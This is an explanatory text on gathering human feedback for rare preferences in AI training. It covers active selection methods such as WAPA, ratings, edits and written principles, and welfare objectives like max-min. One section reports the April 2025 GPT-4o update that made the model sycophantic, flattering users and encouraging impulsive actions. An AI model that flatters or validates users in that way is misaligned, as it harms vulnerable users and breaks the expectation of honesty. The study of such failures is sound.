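A developer with a limited budget can learn more about a rare preference by choosing whom to ask than by collecting comparisons at random. If she knows who is likely to hold the preference, she can ask those people more often. Otherwise, she can have language models predict everyone's choices and pay for human judgments where the predictions seem least accurate. This second method fails for people whose choices all the models mispredict in the same way.

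### Random sampling and oversampling

Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 comparisons between answers that differ in layout, and 1% of her raters use screen readers. Random sampling would give her about 100 comparisons from those raters. If she instead collects 2,000 from them, the standard error of their fitted score gap shrinks by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. The other raters then supply 8,000 comparisons instead of 9,900, which raises their standard error by only 11%.

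Oversampling also shifts the pooled average. In the earlier example, where screen-reader users choose plain paragraphs 95% of the time and others 30%, the pooled share choosing plain paragraphs rises from 31% to 43%. The developer can restore the original proportions by giving each extra comparison less weight in training, but a single reward model will then favour tables as strongly as before. The extra data is most useful for a reward model that can distinguish between users.

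The developer also has to identify screen reader users before collecting comparisons. If she oversamples people over 70 instead, and only a tenth of them use screen readers, only about 200 of every 2,000 comparisons will come from screen reader users.

### Asking where the model is unsure

Active selection uses the current model to decide which comparisons to collect next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* connects it to experimental design, the branch of statistics about choosing which observations to make.

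*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) builds a pipeline of this kind. For each prompt, 30 open models write candidate answers, and several small networks score each one. The pipeline uses the average of these scores as the candidate's score and their spread as a measure of uncertainty. It then selects two candidates, obtains a judgment on them, and retrains the networks after each batch.

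One of the selection rules tested picks the pair of answers whose win probability has the widest plausible range. Suppose two answers have scores of 1 and 0. If each score could be off by 0.2, the first answer's chance of winning is between 65% and 80%. If each could be off by 1, the range is 27% to 95%, so a human judgment of that pair is likely to be more informative.

Melikidze and colleagues also designed two rules that favour pairs likely to differ greatly in quality. They report that these rules match or beat fixed selection methods with as little as one-sixth of the data. However, a language model supplied the judgments. The pipeline also fits one reward for everyone, so the reduction in data applies to learning a single standard of quality.

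Measures of uncertainty like these can't detect the error from averaging groups together. With 10,000 random comparisons from the screen-reader example, the fitted score gap is −0.82 in favour of tables, with a standard error of about 0.02. The correct gap for screen-reader users is +2.94. Networks trained on the same pooled votes would all produce estimates close to −0.82, so their spread would give no reason to collect more comparisons.

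Another common rule, entropy selection, picks comparisons whose predicted outcome is closest to 50–50. It uses much of the budget on near-ties and skips people whose choices the model predicts confidently but wrongly.

### Letting language models label the rest

A developer can stretch her budget by having a language model label most comparisons and paying people to label the rest. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), for dividing those human labels among people whose preferences the model predicts with varying accuracy.

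A written profile, or persona, represents each person. There are $N$ personas with $M$ comparisons each. For persona $i$ and comparison $j$, a small language model reads the profile and estimates the probability $\hat p_{ij}$ that this person prefers the first response. This estimate serves as the training label unless the developer pays for a human label, which replaces it.

The persona's supervision utility measures how accurately the resulting labels represent her preferences:

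$$U_i(S) = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j:\,(i,j)\notin S} \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p_{ij} - Y_{ij})^2\big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of comparisons with human labels, and $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if the person prefers the first response and 0 if she doesn't. The squared difference is the Brier loss. If the model estimates a probability of 0.8 that she prefers the first response, the loss is 0.04 if she does and 0.64 if she prefers the second. A comparison with a human label has no loss.

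The developer wants to choose $S$ within her budget to maximise a welfare function:

$$J(S) = \sum_i w_i\, \frac{(U_i(S) + \varepsilon)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

The priority weight $w_i$ for members of a group the developer designates is $\gamma$ times everyone else's. The inequality parameter $\rho$ is at most 1, and a logarithm replaces the fraction when $\rho = 0$. At $\rho = 1$, only the weighted average of the utilities matters. Lowering $\rho$ increases the credit for improving the labels of people the data currently represents badly. The constant $\varepsilon$, which Ding and colleagues set to 0.5, keeps the formula defined at zero utility and weakens this effect.

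The developer can't calculate the true loss before she has the human labels, so WAPA estimates it with three larger "reference" models. If their average prediction is $\hat\mu_{ij}$, the estimated loss is

$$s_{ij} = \hat\mu_{ij}(1-\hat p_{ij})^2 + (1-\hat\mu_{ij})\,\hat p_{ij}^2 = (\hat p_{ij} - \hat\mu_{ij})^2 + \hat\mu_{ij}(1-\hat\mu_{ij})$$

The first term on the right is large when the reference models contradict the small model, and the second is large when the reference models predict that the options are nearly tied. At each step, WAPA selects the comparison that would raise estimated welfare the most and updates the corresponding persona's utility. It repeats this until the budget runs out.

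This greedy rule takes the largest available gain each time. It maximizes estimated welfare because labelling one persona's comparison doesn't change anyone else's utility, and each further label within a persona adds no more welfare than the one before. The second condition holds because WAPA takes each persona's comparisons with the highest estimated loss first. The proof doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

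### One selection step

Suppose three people have ten comparisons each, and the developer has designated a priority group that includes one of them. For the screen-reader user's most valuable comparison, the small model gives plain paragraphs a 20% chance of being preferred, while the reference models average 90%. The estimated loss is 0.9 × 0.8² + 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.58. Since this is one of her ten comparisons, a human label would raise her utility by a tenth of that, from 0.70 to 0.758.

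The table gives the welfare gain from each person's best comparison under three settings, leaving out the constant that makes the priority weights add up to 1.

| Person | Utility now | Estimated loss | Gain, γ = 1, ρ = 1 | Gain, γ = 2, ρ = 1 | Gain, γ = 2, ρ = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-reader user | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.0169 |
| Typical user | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.0103 |
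| Priority-group member | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.041 | 0.082 | 0.0124 |

With equal weights and no concern for inequality, the typical user gets the label. If the priority weight is doubled, the priority-group member gets it instead. If $\rho$ is also lowered to −5, the screen-reader user gets it. Her utility then rises to 0.758, so helping her again is worth less. If her next comparison has an estimated loss of 0.40, the gain from labeling it is 0.0092, so the next label goes to the priority-group member.

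### What human labels for a fifth of the data achieved

Ding and colleagues tested WAPA mainly on Roleplay, a collection of synthetic personas whose preferences also come from a language model. Its Africa set has 77 personas with 612 comparisons each, so a 20% budget allows 9,424 labels. The table shows how accurately the completed labels for that set matched the true ones, measured as average utility from 0 to 100. The tail score again covers the worst-served tenth. This test used equal weights and $\rho = 1$.

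| Selection method | Average | Tail score |
|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| Random | 85.5 | 81.8 |
| Entropy | 86.8 | 81.8 |
| BAL-PM | 87.0 | 83.4 |
| WAPA | 90.4 | 87.5 |
| Selection that uses the true labels | 96.8 | 94.6 |

BAL-PM, an earlier active method, selects for disagreement among models and for varied prompts. Entropy selection did better than random sampling on average but no better for the worst-served personas, even though the small model was given each persona's profile. On OpinionQA, which contains survey answers from real Americans, entropy selection had a lower tail score than random sampling in three of the four regions.

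The researchers then trained the small model, Qwen3-4B, with DPO on the mixed labels and tested its predictions on new comparisons. With $\gamma = 2$ and $\rho = -5$, WAPA recovered 75–86% of the average gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone, while BAL-PM recovered 50–59%. WAPA's tail score was 0.70 to 1.33 points higher than BAL-PM's. These ranges cover four sets of personas and include people who weren't in the training data.

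WAPA closed most of the gap, but the gap was only 1.4 to 1.9 points. For the worst-served tenth of training personas in the Africa set, the policy predicted 67.3% of choices correctly after training on AI labels alone, 68.7% with BAL-PM, 70.7% with WAPA and 71.4% with all the true labels.

WAPA recovered only 28.5–33.1% of the average gap when Llama-3.1-8B replaced Qwen3-4B. Its absolute gain was larger than with Qwen, at about 2 points, but training on all the true labels improved Llama by more than 6 points.

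Thirteen people also ranked answers from four trained policies on 96 cases, without knowing which policy produced each answer. On average, they ranked WAPA's answers above those from random and entropy selection. However, they judged how well the answers suited a fictional profile, not themselves, and the researchers had picked the cases partly for readability. Where several people ranked the same answers, they agreed on only 48% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

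### Did the priorities matter?

With equal weights, lowering $\rho$ from 1 to −5 raised the tail score of the labels by only 0.08 to 0.29 points. One likely reason is that the small model predicted most Roleplay personas about equally well. In the Africa set, average utility before any human labels was 0.82, and the worst-served tenth averaged 0.77. At $\rho = -5$, a small improvement for someone at 0.77 counts only $(1.32/1.27)^6 \approx 1.3$ times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.82.

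The parameter can make more difference when the model serves some people much better than others. In the Midwest part of OpinionQA, the same two averages were 0.43 and 0.24, so an improvement for someone in the lowest tenth counts about four times as much. Changing to $\gamma = 2$ and $\rho = -5$ raised WAPA's tail score by 0.9 points in the Midwest and by up to 3.3 points in the other regions. But Ding and colleagues didn't train a policy on the OpinionQA labels.

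On Roleplay, changing the priorities barely affected the trained policy. With $\rho = 1$, doubling the weight of a designated tenth of personas gave them over a third of the human labels and raised the accuracy of their labels by 9 to 10 points. Yet the policy's predictions for those personas on new comparisons became about 0.1 points worse on the two sets where the researchers tested this. Across four combinations of $\gamma$ and $\rho$, no score for training personas varied by more than 0.13 points.

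The researchers chose the designated group at random, so its members had no particular need in common that a model could learn from extra labels. Screen-reader users do share such a need, and extra labels might help them more, but this experiment can't show that.

Improving the AI labels had a larger effect. When Ding and colleagues replaced each remaining AI label with a weighted average of the predictions for similar personas, the policy's tail score rose by 0.25 to 0.58 points.

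Better AI labels also reduce the advantage of choosing carefully whom to ask. In the Africa set, WAPA's labels scored 4.9 points higher on average than random sampling's when the small model labelled the remaining comparisons, but only 1.6 points higher when the reference models did. With no human input, the reference models' labels scored 85.3, almost matching the 85.5 from the small model's labels with a random fifth replaced by human ones. A developer who is already paying to run the reference models should therefore consider training on their labels directly.

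### When every model makes the same mistake

WAPA can miss the people it is meant to help because it relies on the reference models to identify bad predictions. Suppose a screen-reader user's profile doesn't mention her screen reader. The small model and all three reference models predict a 5% chance that she will choose plain paragraphs, but she chooses them 95% of the time. The estimated loss is 0 + 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05, while the true expected loss is 0.95 × 0.95² + 0.05 × 0.05², or about 0.86.

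If most of her comparisons are like this, her estimated utility is 0.95 but her true utility is 0.14. A human label for her appears to be worth very little, and a negative $\rho$ lowers her priority further because she already appears well served. Selecting comparisons on which the reference models disagree wouldn't help either, since the models all agree on hers.

The experiments suggest that WAPA depends heavily on the reference models being right. When Ding and colleagues removed the close-call term from the estimated loss, average utility changed by at most 0.07 points. Nearly all the average benefit therefore came from comparisons on which the reference models contradicted the small model. WAPA also chose the whole batch before collecting any human answers, so it couldn't follow up on a surprising answer by asking the same person more questions.

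A developer could reduce this risk by spending part of the budget on randomly chosen comparisons. Labeling five random comparisons for each of the 77 personas in the Africa set would use about 4% of the human budget. If the models were wrong about most of one persona's choices, those five labels would probably reveal it. But if they were wrong about only one comparison in 200, the five labels would have a 97.5% chance of missing it.

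### Choosing the rater and the question together

WAPA assumes that every persona is available to answer. *Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, studies surveys in which only some people can take part. Its method chooses one question and a limited number of respondents in each round, then predicts everyone else's answers.

A language model trained on earlier survey answers scores each possible question by its expected information gain, which is how much the answers are expected to reduce uncertainty about a set of target questions. To choose respondents, the method uses a neural network that places people with similar backgrounds and answers near one another. If the budget allows k respondents, the method divides people into k clusters and asks the person at the centre of each. The network then predicts everyone else's answers, and later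 rounds treat these predictions as real answers.

On a US election survey with 10% of people answering in each round, this improved accuracy on the target questions by 17.1% relative to the best alternative after one round, and by 12.6% after four. In a separate test, raising the share of respondents from 10% to 50% increased overall accuracy only from 48.8% to 50.7%, but accuracy for the 5% of people who were hardest to predict rose from 32.2% to 56.1%. Part of that difference comes from how the researchers defined the group, since they picked the people whose predictions improved most when their real answers were available.

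Asking the person at the centre of a cluster favours typical people. Before anyone has answered, the network has only background details such as age and education, so a screen-reader user may share a cluster with people who like tables. The method would then use their answers to fill in hers.

Dual active learning, which also chooses raters and questions together, can have a similar problem if it uses one reward function with a reliability parameter for each rater. Such a model treats a rater who consistently disagrees with the others as careless. Suppose a rater chooses the better response with probability $p = \sigma(\lambda\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the score gap and $\lambda$ is her reliability. One vote from her provides $\lambda^2 p(1-p)$ units of statistical information about the gap. For a gap of 1, that is about 0.20 if $\lambda = 1$ and 0.01 if $\lambda = 0.2$. A rule that seeks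 the most information per vote would therefore rarely choose the screen-reader user.

Expected information gain also doesn't measure how much a preference matters. If 1% of people use a screen reader, finding out whether someone does removes an average of 0.08 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit for a trait that divides people evenly. Choosing questions by information gain alone would therefore put the evenly divided trait first, even if it only affects mild preferences.

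## What can feedback other than pairwise choices reveal?

Even when a developer asks the right person, a comparison doesn't record how strongly she prefers a response, why she chose it, or whether she wanted something that neither response offered. For example, a screen-reader user who is offered two tables has to choose one even if she wants neither. Ratings, written comments, conversations, edits and written rules can fill some of these gaps, but they can also mislead.

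### What people ask for in their own words

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines what people request when they aren't choosing between two answers. It uses the survey that accompanies PRISM's conversations, in which 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries wrote a few sentences telling an AI model how to behave. One researcher coded every answer for about 50 values, noting whether the person wanted each value, rejected it or had mixed feelings. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and the two coders' agreement was moderate (0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

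People asked for truthfulness most often (49%), and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. They meant different things by truth. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side of an argument, and a few wanted unpopular views. About 15% mentioned whether an AI should seem human, of whom 57% were in favour and 33% against. Only 2% asked for privacy, but the other 98% may want it too, because the answers averaged 40 words and so show what came to mind first.

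Some answers describe needs that votes would be unlikely to reveal. One person asked the AI to "understand me when I have a difficult time explaining my needs", and another wanted it to be somewhat trauma-informed. Many requests were conditional, such as that the AI should never sound human unless the user asks it to. People can't express a condition like this by voting, because a vote applies only to the two responses on the screen.

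People can vote against what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the PRISM conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims, nine of which contained an error. In two cases the user had picked the option with the most errors. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that comparisons also tend to favour assertive answers.

Researchers have to sort free text into categories before they can count it, and they can lose a rare preference at that stage too. The coding scheme left out specific requests about brevity or style of language because the study was about broader values, so a request for answers without tables would probably not have been counted.

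### Ratings of strength

Suppose model A warns about a dangerous drug interaction that model B misses, while B writes a slightly better thank-you letter. Comparisons on these two prompts give each model one win, no matter how much more the developer cares about the warning. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use a case like this in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* to prove that no training method can always find the preferred model from comparisons alone.

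Ordinary training makes trade-offs between prompts. In a DPO run that Whitfill and Slocum tracked, the average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than at the start. The data did not indicate on which prompts worse performance would matter least.

Their remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to get one response instead of the other. They chose money because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas a 5 on a five-point scale isn't five times as good as a 1. If $w$ is the amount a rater would pay to move from response $y$ to response $y'$, training minimises

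$$\sum \big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

This is the least-squares regression mentioned earlier, so with enough data the fitted score gap equals the average amount.

Five raters gave amounts as well as choices for more than 25,000 pairs of responses. They said this took 6–10% longer than only choosing. In a small test, raters chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on amounts favoured the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on votes.

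Whitfill and Slocum also trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on the full dataset. The table shows how often the model favoured the response that raters preferred, on pairs it hadn't seen.

| Test pairs | Trained on votes | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All pairs, weighted by the amount offered | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Substantive differences only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
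| Stylistic differences only | 66.7% | 55.6% |

Both versions were barely better than guessing overall. Training on amounts mainly raised accuracy on pairs with more at stake and lowered it on matters of style. That shift is desirable for a rare but serious question about medicines, though the experiment didn't test rare prompts separately.

Money is a poor measure of need when people have different incomes. A poorer student might offer $2 to hear about the Pell Grant, and a richer one $5 not to, although the poorer student has far more at stake. Whitfill and Slocum also divide each rater's amounts by their standard deviation to put everyone on a similar scale, which hides the difference when one person has more at stake than another on every prompt. Neither problem undermines their aim of learning a single developer's priorities, but both matter to anyone who uses the method to protect a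 minority. The payments were also hypothetical, and a rater who knows larger numbers count for more has a reason to exaggerate.

### Reasons and critiques

A written reason can identify the feature that a rater cares about, which might otherwise take many comparisons to isolate. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show how a sentence can enter training. They treat it as a choice from all the sentences the person could have used, and let each sentence stand for every behaviour that fits it. For a chatbot, "don't use tables" would stand for all the responses without tables. The probability that a person says sentence $s$ is then

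$$P(s \mid r) = \frac{e^{\lambda\, \bar r(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\lambda\, \bar r(s')}}$$

where $\bar r(s)$ is the average score of the responses that fit the sentence and $\lambda$ is the person's reliability. At $\lambda = 0$ she speaks at random, and at very high values she always picks the sentence that best describes what she wants. Fitting this formula raises the scores of plain answers on every topic the sentence covers, including topics on which she has never voted.

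However, the reason a person gives may not be the real one. Someone who calls a table "too long" might really dislike the format and find a longer paragraph easy to follow. A reward model trained on that stated reason would then favor shorter answers even where length wasn't the problem.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl et al., 2025) compares six kinds of feedback on ten simulated robot and driving tasks. Descriptions of which situations are good or bad generally gave the best results, and were less affected than comparisons when the researchers added errors. But a program produced these descriptions by averaging the true reward over groups of similar situations. Written comments from real users would be far vaguer, so the result only shows how useful descriptions could be if they were this precise.

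### A conversation about what someone wants

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, use a conversation to help a person work out her preferences, then use the transcript as her reward model:

1. The system shows her a varied set of examples, and she explains what she thinks of each one.
2. A language model guesses which features she is paying attention to and suggests others she might consider. She responds, and she can go back and revise her earlier answers.
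3. The system asks about another example, the one whose label it is least sure of.
4. A language model reads the whole conversation and judges new examples as she would.

This reward model doesn't depend on a basis learned from other users' votes. When a screen-reader user explains that tables don't work for her, the language model can apply that preference even if no other user has mentioned it.

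In the first study, 21 people recruited at the University of Waterloo judged whether a character in a simple farming game behaved respectfully. They used 12 different criteria between them, and only one pair of participants relied on the same set. The conversational model's accuracy was 68%, compared with 59% for a version that had participants' explanations but no reflective dialogue. A small neural network trained on 30 labels from one person also reached 59%, while a network trained on everyone's pooled labels reached 48%, about the same as guessing.

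The second study asked nine people what a self-driving car should do in various moral dilemmas. The dialogue raised accuracy from 53% to 65%, but a small network trained on 30 of a person's labels reached 79%, and one trained on everyone's labels reached 77%. The conversations took more than 18 minutes on average, long enough to label nearly 80 dilemmas at the participants' pace. A conversation therefore seems most worthwhile when people's standards differ a lot and simple labels don't reveal them.

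Several participants in the first study changed their idea of respect after reading the system's suggestions. Blair and colleagues regard this as useful reflection, since people often form preferences only when they think about a new situation. But participants labelled the test examples after the conversation, so the system may have predicted their answers better partly because it had influenced them. This could especially affect someone with an unusual need if the suggestions mostly reflect common concerns. The system ran on GPT-3.5, and Blair and colleagues didn't test it on an assistant's answers.

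### Edits and instructions

A screen-reader user who is offered two tables can rewrite one as paragraphs. Jeon and colleagues interpret an improvement like this as a comparison in which the new version beats the original, so a developer can use it in ordinary DPO with the edited answer as the chosen response. Unlike a comparison between two of the assistant's own answers, an edit can contain something that the assistant would almost never have written.

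An edit doesn't show that the rest of the answer was good, since the user may have fixed a table and ignored a factual error. The edit may also reflect someone else's preferences, as when the user rewrites an answer for a colleague with different tastes.

A lack of edits does not always mean approval, since a user who gives up on an unreadable table leaves the same record as one who likes it. Jeon and colleagues propose a framework in which doing nothing can count as a choice. For example, a person who lets a robot carry on when she could have switched it off gives some evidence that she is satisfied. But they warn that guessing wrongly about a person's options can lead to wrong conclusions about what she wants.

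An assistant can follow an explicit instruction such as "never give me tables" without any training if it stores the instruction and reads it before each answer. This is probably the easiest way to serve a rare preference that the user knows she has. The main difficulty is determining the instruction's scope, because "no tables, please" may apply to one document or to everything she asks from then on. The conditions in the PRISM answers suggest that people often have a particular scope in mind, so the assistant may need to ask what it is.

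### Thumbs up and the GPT-4o update

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which collect feedback from users on the questions they actually ask. The buttons reach people whom a company might never hire as raters. Lambert notes that methods such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization can train directly on these ratings of single responses. Jeon and colleagues offer one interpretation of approval, which is that the response was better than the user expected. If so, a screen-reader user who has come to expect tables might stop giving them a thumbs-down.

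On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy the votes caused. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term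 feedback.

OpenAI had also tested the update on a small number of users before the full release, and those users seemed to like it. Average approval, like average accuracy, can hide harm to a small group. Even the users harmed by sycophancy may approve of it, because someone in distress may like an answer that encourages a bad decision.

### Expert judgment

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company went ahead because the user tests were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking releases based on such judgments, even when the measured results look good.

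The testers hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone. Their judgment was a good reason to investigate further, but the company couldn't tell from it what to fix.

Experts can give more precise feedback on questions that ordinary raters can't judge. In one PRISM conversation, a user who knew a lot about Italian comics kept testing the model until it made something up. Similarly, a pharmacist could label the drug questions that InstructGPT's contractors were told to skip. For such questions, a few dozen expert labels may be more useful than thousands of votes from people who can't tell which answer is dangerous.

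But expertise in one area doesn't carry over to others. A pharmacist can say which warning an answer needs, but not whether a blind patient will be able to find it. Experts are also few, so anything they all overlook can affect every label.

### Written principles

A written principle can cover cases that almost never appear in pairwise comparisons. If a developer writes that an answer must name a dangerous drug interaction in its first line, a language model can apply this rule to thousands of invented questions and label the better response to each. The model still needs accurate information about which drugs interact, but raters don't need to have compared answers about those drugs. Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, has a language model judge responses against a short list of principles.

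A principle has no effect unless the developer applies it. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the new reward signal encouraged it.

The people who write the principles also have to think of the rare case. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale criticise Constitutional AI for drawing its principles from sources such as AI laboratories and the UN's declaration of human rights, without wide public participation. They found only one attempt to involve the public, and it included only US citizens. Someone at a laboratory will probably think of drug interactions, but may not know that emoji are tedious to listen to through a screen reader. Principles are therefore likely to help more with rare situations than with users who have rare needs.

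Broad principles also leave much of the disagreement unresolved. An instruction to be truthful would please nearly half the PRISM respondents, but it wouldn't settle whether to present the experts' view or every view.

### Combining different kinds of feedback

Jeon and colleagues' framework gives a common way to use all this evidence. Each piece of feedback is a choice $c_i$ from a set of options $C_i$, whether the options are two responses, two buttons or all the sentences a person might write. If $k(i)$ is the type of feedback, the probability of a reward function given all the evidence is

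$$P(r \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(r) \prod_i \frac{e^{\lambda_{k(i)}\, \bar r(c_i)}}{\sum_{c \in C_i} e^{\lambda_{k(i)}\, \bar r(c)}}$$

Here $P(r)$ is how plausible the reward function $r$ was before the feedback, and $\bar r(c)$ is the average score of the responses that option $c$ stands for. All feedback types share one reward function, but each has its own reliability $\lambda_k$.

Suppose a user recovering from an eating disorder doesn't want nutrition figures in recipes. The system starts with two possibilities that it treats as equally likely: a recipe without figures scores one point higher for her, or one point lower. Each piece of feedback with reliability $\lambda$ multiplies the odds by $e^\lambda$ in favour of the possibility it supports.

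She has compared 20 pairs of recipes, one with figures and one without. She picked the recipe with figures 12 times because she preferred those dishes. Her choices are therefore weak evidence about the figures, and the system gives each a reliability of 0.2. Choices for figures outnumber choices against by four, so the log-odds in favour of figures are 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, which leaves a 31% chance that she wants them left out.

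She then writes, "Please leave out the calories and other figures. They make my eating disorder worse." If this request has a reliability of 4, it counts as much as 20 of the silent comparisons. The total becomes 4 − 0.8 = 3.2 in favour of leaving the figures out, and the probability rises to 96%.

### One vocal user

The same calculation goes wrong if the system learns one reward function for everybody. Suppose 100 other people each compare one pair of recipes, and 60 choose the version with figures, a margin of 20. Their net evidence is 20 × 0.2 = 4, so her single request cancels it out. If she repeats the request in ten conversations and the system treats each as independent evidence, a margin of 200 comparisons would be needed to balance her requests. The assistant might then remove nutrition figures from everyone's recipes, including those of people with diabetes who use the carbohydrate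 figures to work out their insulin.

A user's request is good evidence about what she needs but weak evidence about what anyone else needs. A developer can mostly avoid overgeneralizing from it by applying it only to her personal reward model and by counting repeated requests from one person as little more than one.

The assumed reliability matters even for a single user. If she were joking or cooking for a friend, a reliability of 4 would be far too high. With a reliability of 1, her request would raise the probability only to 55%, which would be a good reason to ask her what she meant.

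*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) shows that overestimating a person's reliability does more harm than underestimating it. When she makes a mistake, the probability of that feedback under her true preferences falls exponentially as the assumed reliability rises. If she makes no mistakes, underestimating her reliability makes the system less certain, but her true preferences remain among those that fit best.

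One paper recommends measuring reliability separately for each type of feedback. In its experiments, researchers gave people a known goal, asked for feedback that served it and calculated how often the feedback was right. In simulated navigation tasks, reliabilities fitted this way led to better results than a standard value of 1, especially when people made many errors. A developer could do something similar by asking raters to edit answers for a described reader, then checking whether the edits meet that reader's needs.

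Adding more types of feedback doesn't guarantee a better reward model. Metz and colleagues trained a separate model on each of their six types and averaged the predictions. One version gave more weight to models whose predictions were more certain. On one simulated robot, the combination matched the best single type, but on another it did no better than the single types did on average, and sometimes worse. Xu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that combinations can beat a single type, but its main results are more mixed.

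## When should a rare preference change what everyone gets?

A rare preference has to change everyone's default only if the assistant can't meet it separately. When it can't, whether to change the default depends on how much other people would lose and how much priority the developer gives to people who are badly served.

The assistant can often satisfy a rare preference for only the users who have it. Once it has stored the screen-reader user's instruction about tables, it gives her plain paragraphs without changing anyone else's answers.

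An assistant that doesn't know who is asking can ask the user a question or add a line to its answer. Either one is a small burden on every user. Suppose a question loses each user 0.01 units of value, and knowing the answer gains 0.30 for users with an unusual need. If 5% of users have that need, asking everyone gains an average of 0.015 per user, which is more than the 0.01 lost, so it is worth doing. If only 1% have it, the average gain is 0.003, and the assistant should ask only when the prompt makes the need more likely. For example, a question about paying for college makes it more likely that the user needs to know about the Pell Grant.

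Some conflicts remain. A new user has to get some default before the assistant knows anything about her. Other decisions affect several people at once. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) includes the case of allocating donated kidneys, where there can be only one ranking of the patients.

### Three objectives, three answers

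Suppose 95% of users belong to one group and 5% to another, and a developer must choose one of three policies for all of them. The table shows each policy's score for each group, from 0 to 1.

| Policy | 95% group | 5% group | Average | Average log | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.865 | −0.181 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.595 | −0.520 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.856 | −0.167 | 0.40 |

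A has the highest average score. B is best under the max-min objective, which depends only on the worst-served group's score. C has the highest average logarithm of the scores because logarithms measure proportional changes, and moving from A to C doubles the small group's score while lowering everyone else's by about 2%.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) treats all three objectives as members of one family. With group shares $\eta_g$ and scores $u_g$, the family can be written as

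$$W_\rho = \Big(\sum_g \eta_g\, u_g^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}$$

At $\rho = 1$ this is the average. As $\rho$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, or Nash welfare, which ranks policies in the same order as the average log score. As $\rho$ approaches $-\infty$ it becomes the lowest score. In this example, A is best when $\rho$ is above about 0.43, and C is best when $\rho$ is between about −7.6 and 0.43. B is best only when $\rho$ is below about −7.6, so a developer would need a rather extreme aversion to inequality to choose it.

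Unlike max-min, the other two objectives depend on group size. C has a higher average score than A once the smaller group exceeds about 9% of users. C has a higher average log score once that group exceeds about 3%, so a group of 1% would lose out under both objectives.

### The case for the average

Wojtowicz and colleagues cite John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. If society's preferences follow the standard axioms for choice under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then its preferences must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also defends averaging by appeal to widely accepted axioms, but notes that its utilities concern definite outcomes, whereas the theorem concerns lotteries.

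Harsanyi's theorem doesn't require equal weights. If the developer counts each member of the 5% group as more than 1.9 ordinary users, C beats A on a weighted average. Someone who accepts the theorem's axioms can still give a minority priority, but has to defend the weight.

There is also a practical argument for equal weights. If everyone is in the minority on 5% of prompts and in the majority on the rest, each person gets 0.865 over time under policy A and 0.856 under C, so everyone is better off with A. This argument works for preferences that are scattered across the population, but it doesn't apply to the screen-reader user, who is in the minority on nearly every prompt she sends.

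### The case for the log and for max-min

Average log suits cases like C, where a small sacrifice by many people helps a few people a lot. But it handles very low welfare poorly. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that if even one person has zero welfare, both the Nash and the egalitarian objective are zero, however well everyone else does. If policy A gave the 5% group zero welfare, even B would rank above it.

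*MaxMin-RLHF* takes its objective from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which is to maximise the lowest individual utility. The rule is most convincing when low utility means people can't use the assistant at all. For example, if a blind user can't read an answer, slightly better tables for sighted users don't seem to make up for it, however many of them benefit.

But the losses to everyone else can be very large. Under policy B, 19 people each get 0.28 less than under C so that one person can get 0.10 more. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) calls strict max-min extreme and describes softer versions that give people less weight the better off they are. If a developer ranks 100 users from worst served to best and gives each one 2% less weight than the one before, C scores higher.

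A group may also score lowest because its estimate is noisy. Suppose 20 groups all have a true score of 0.80 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. The lowest estimate will be about 0.71 on average, and max-min training would concentrate on whichever group got it by chance. A developer can reduce this risk by retesting the lowest-scoring group on fresh data before acting.

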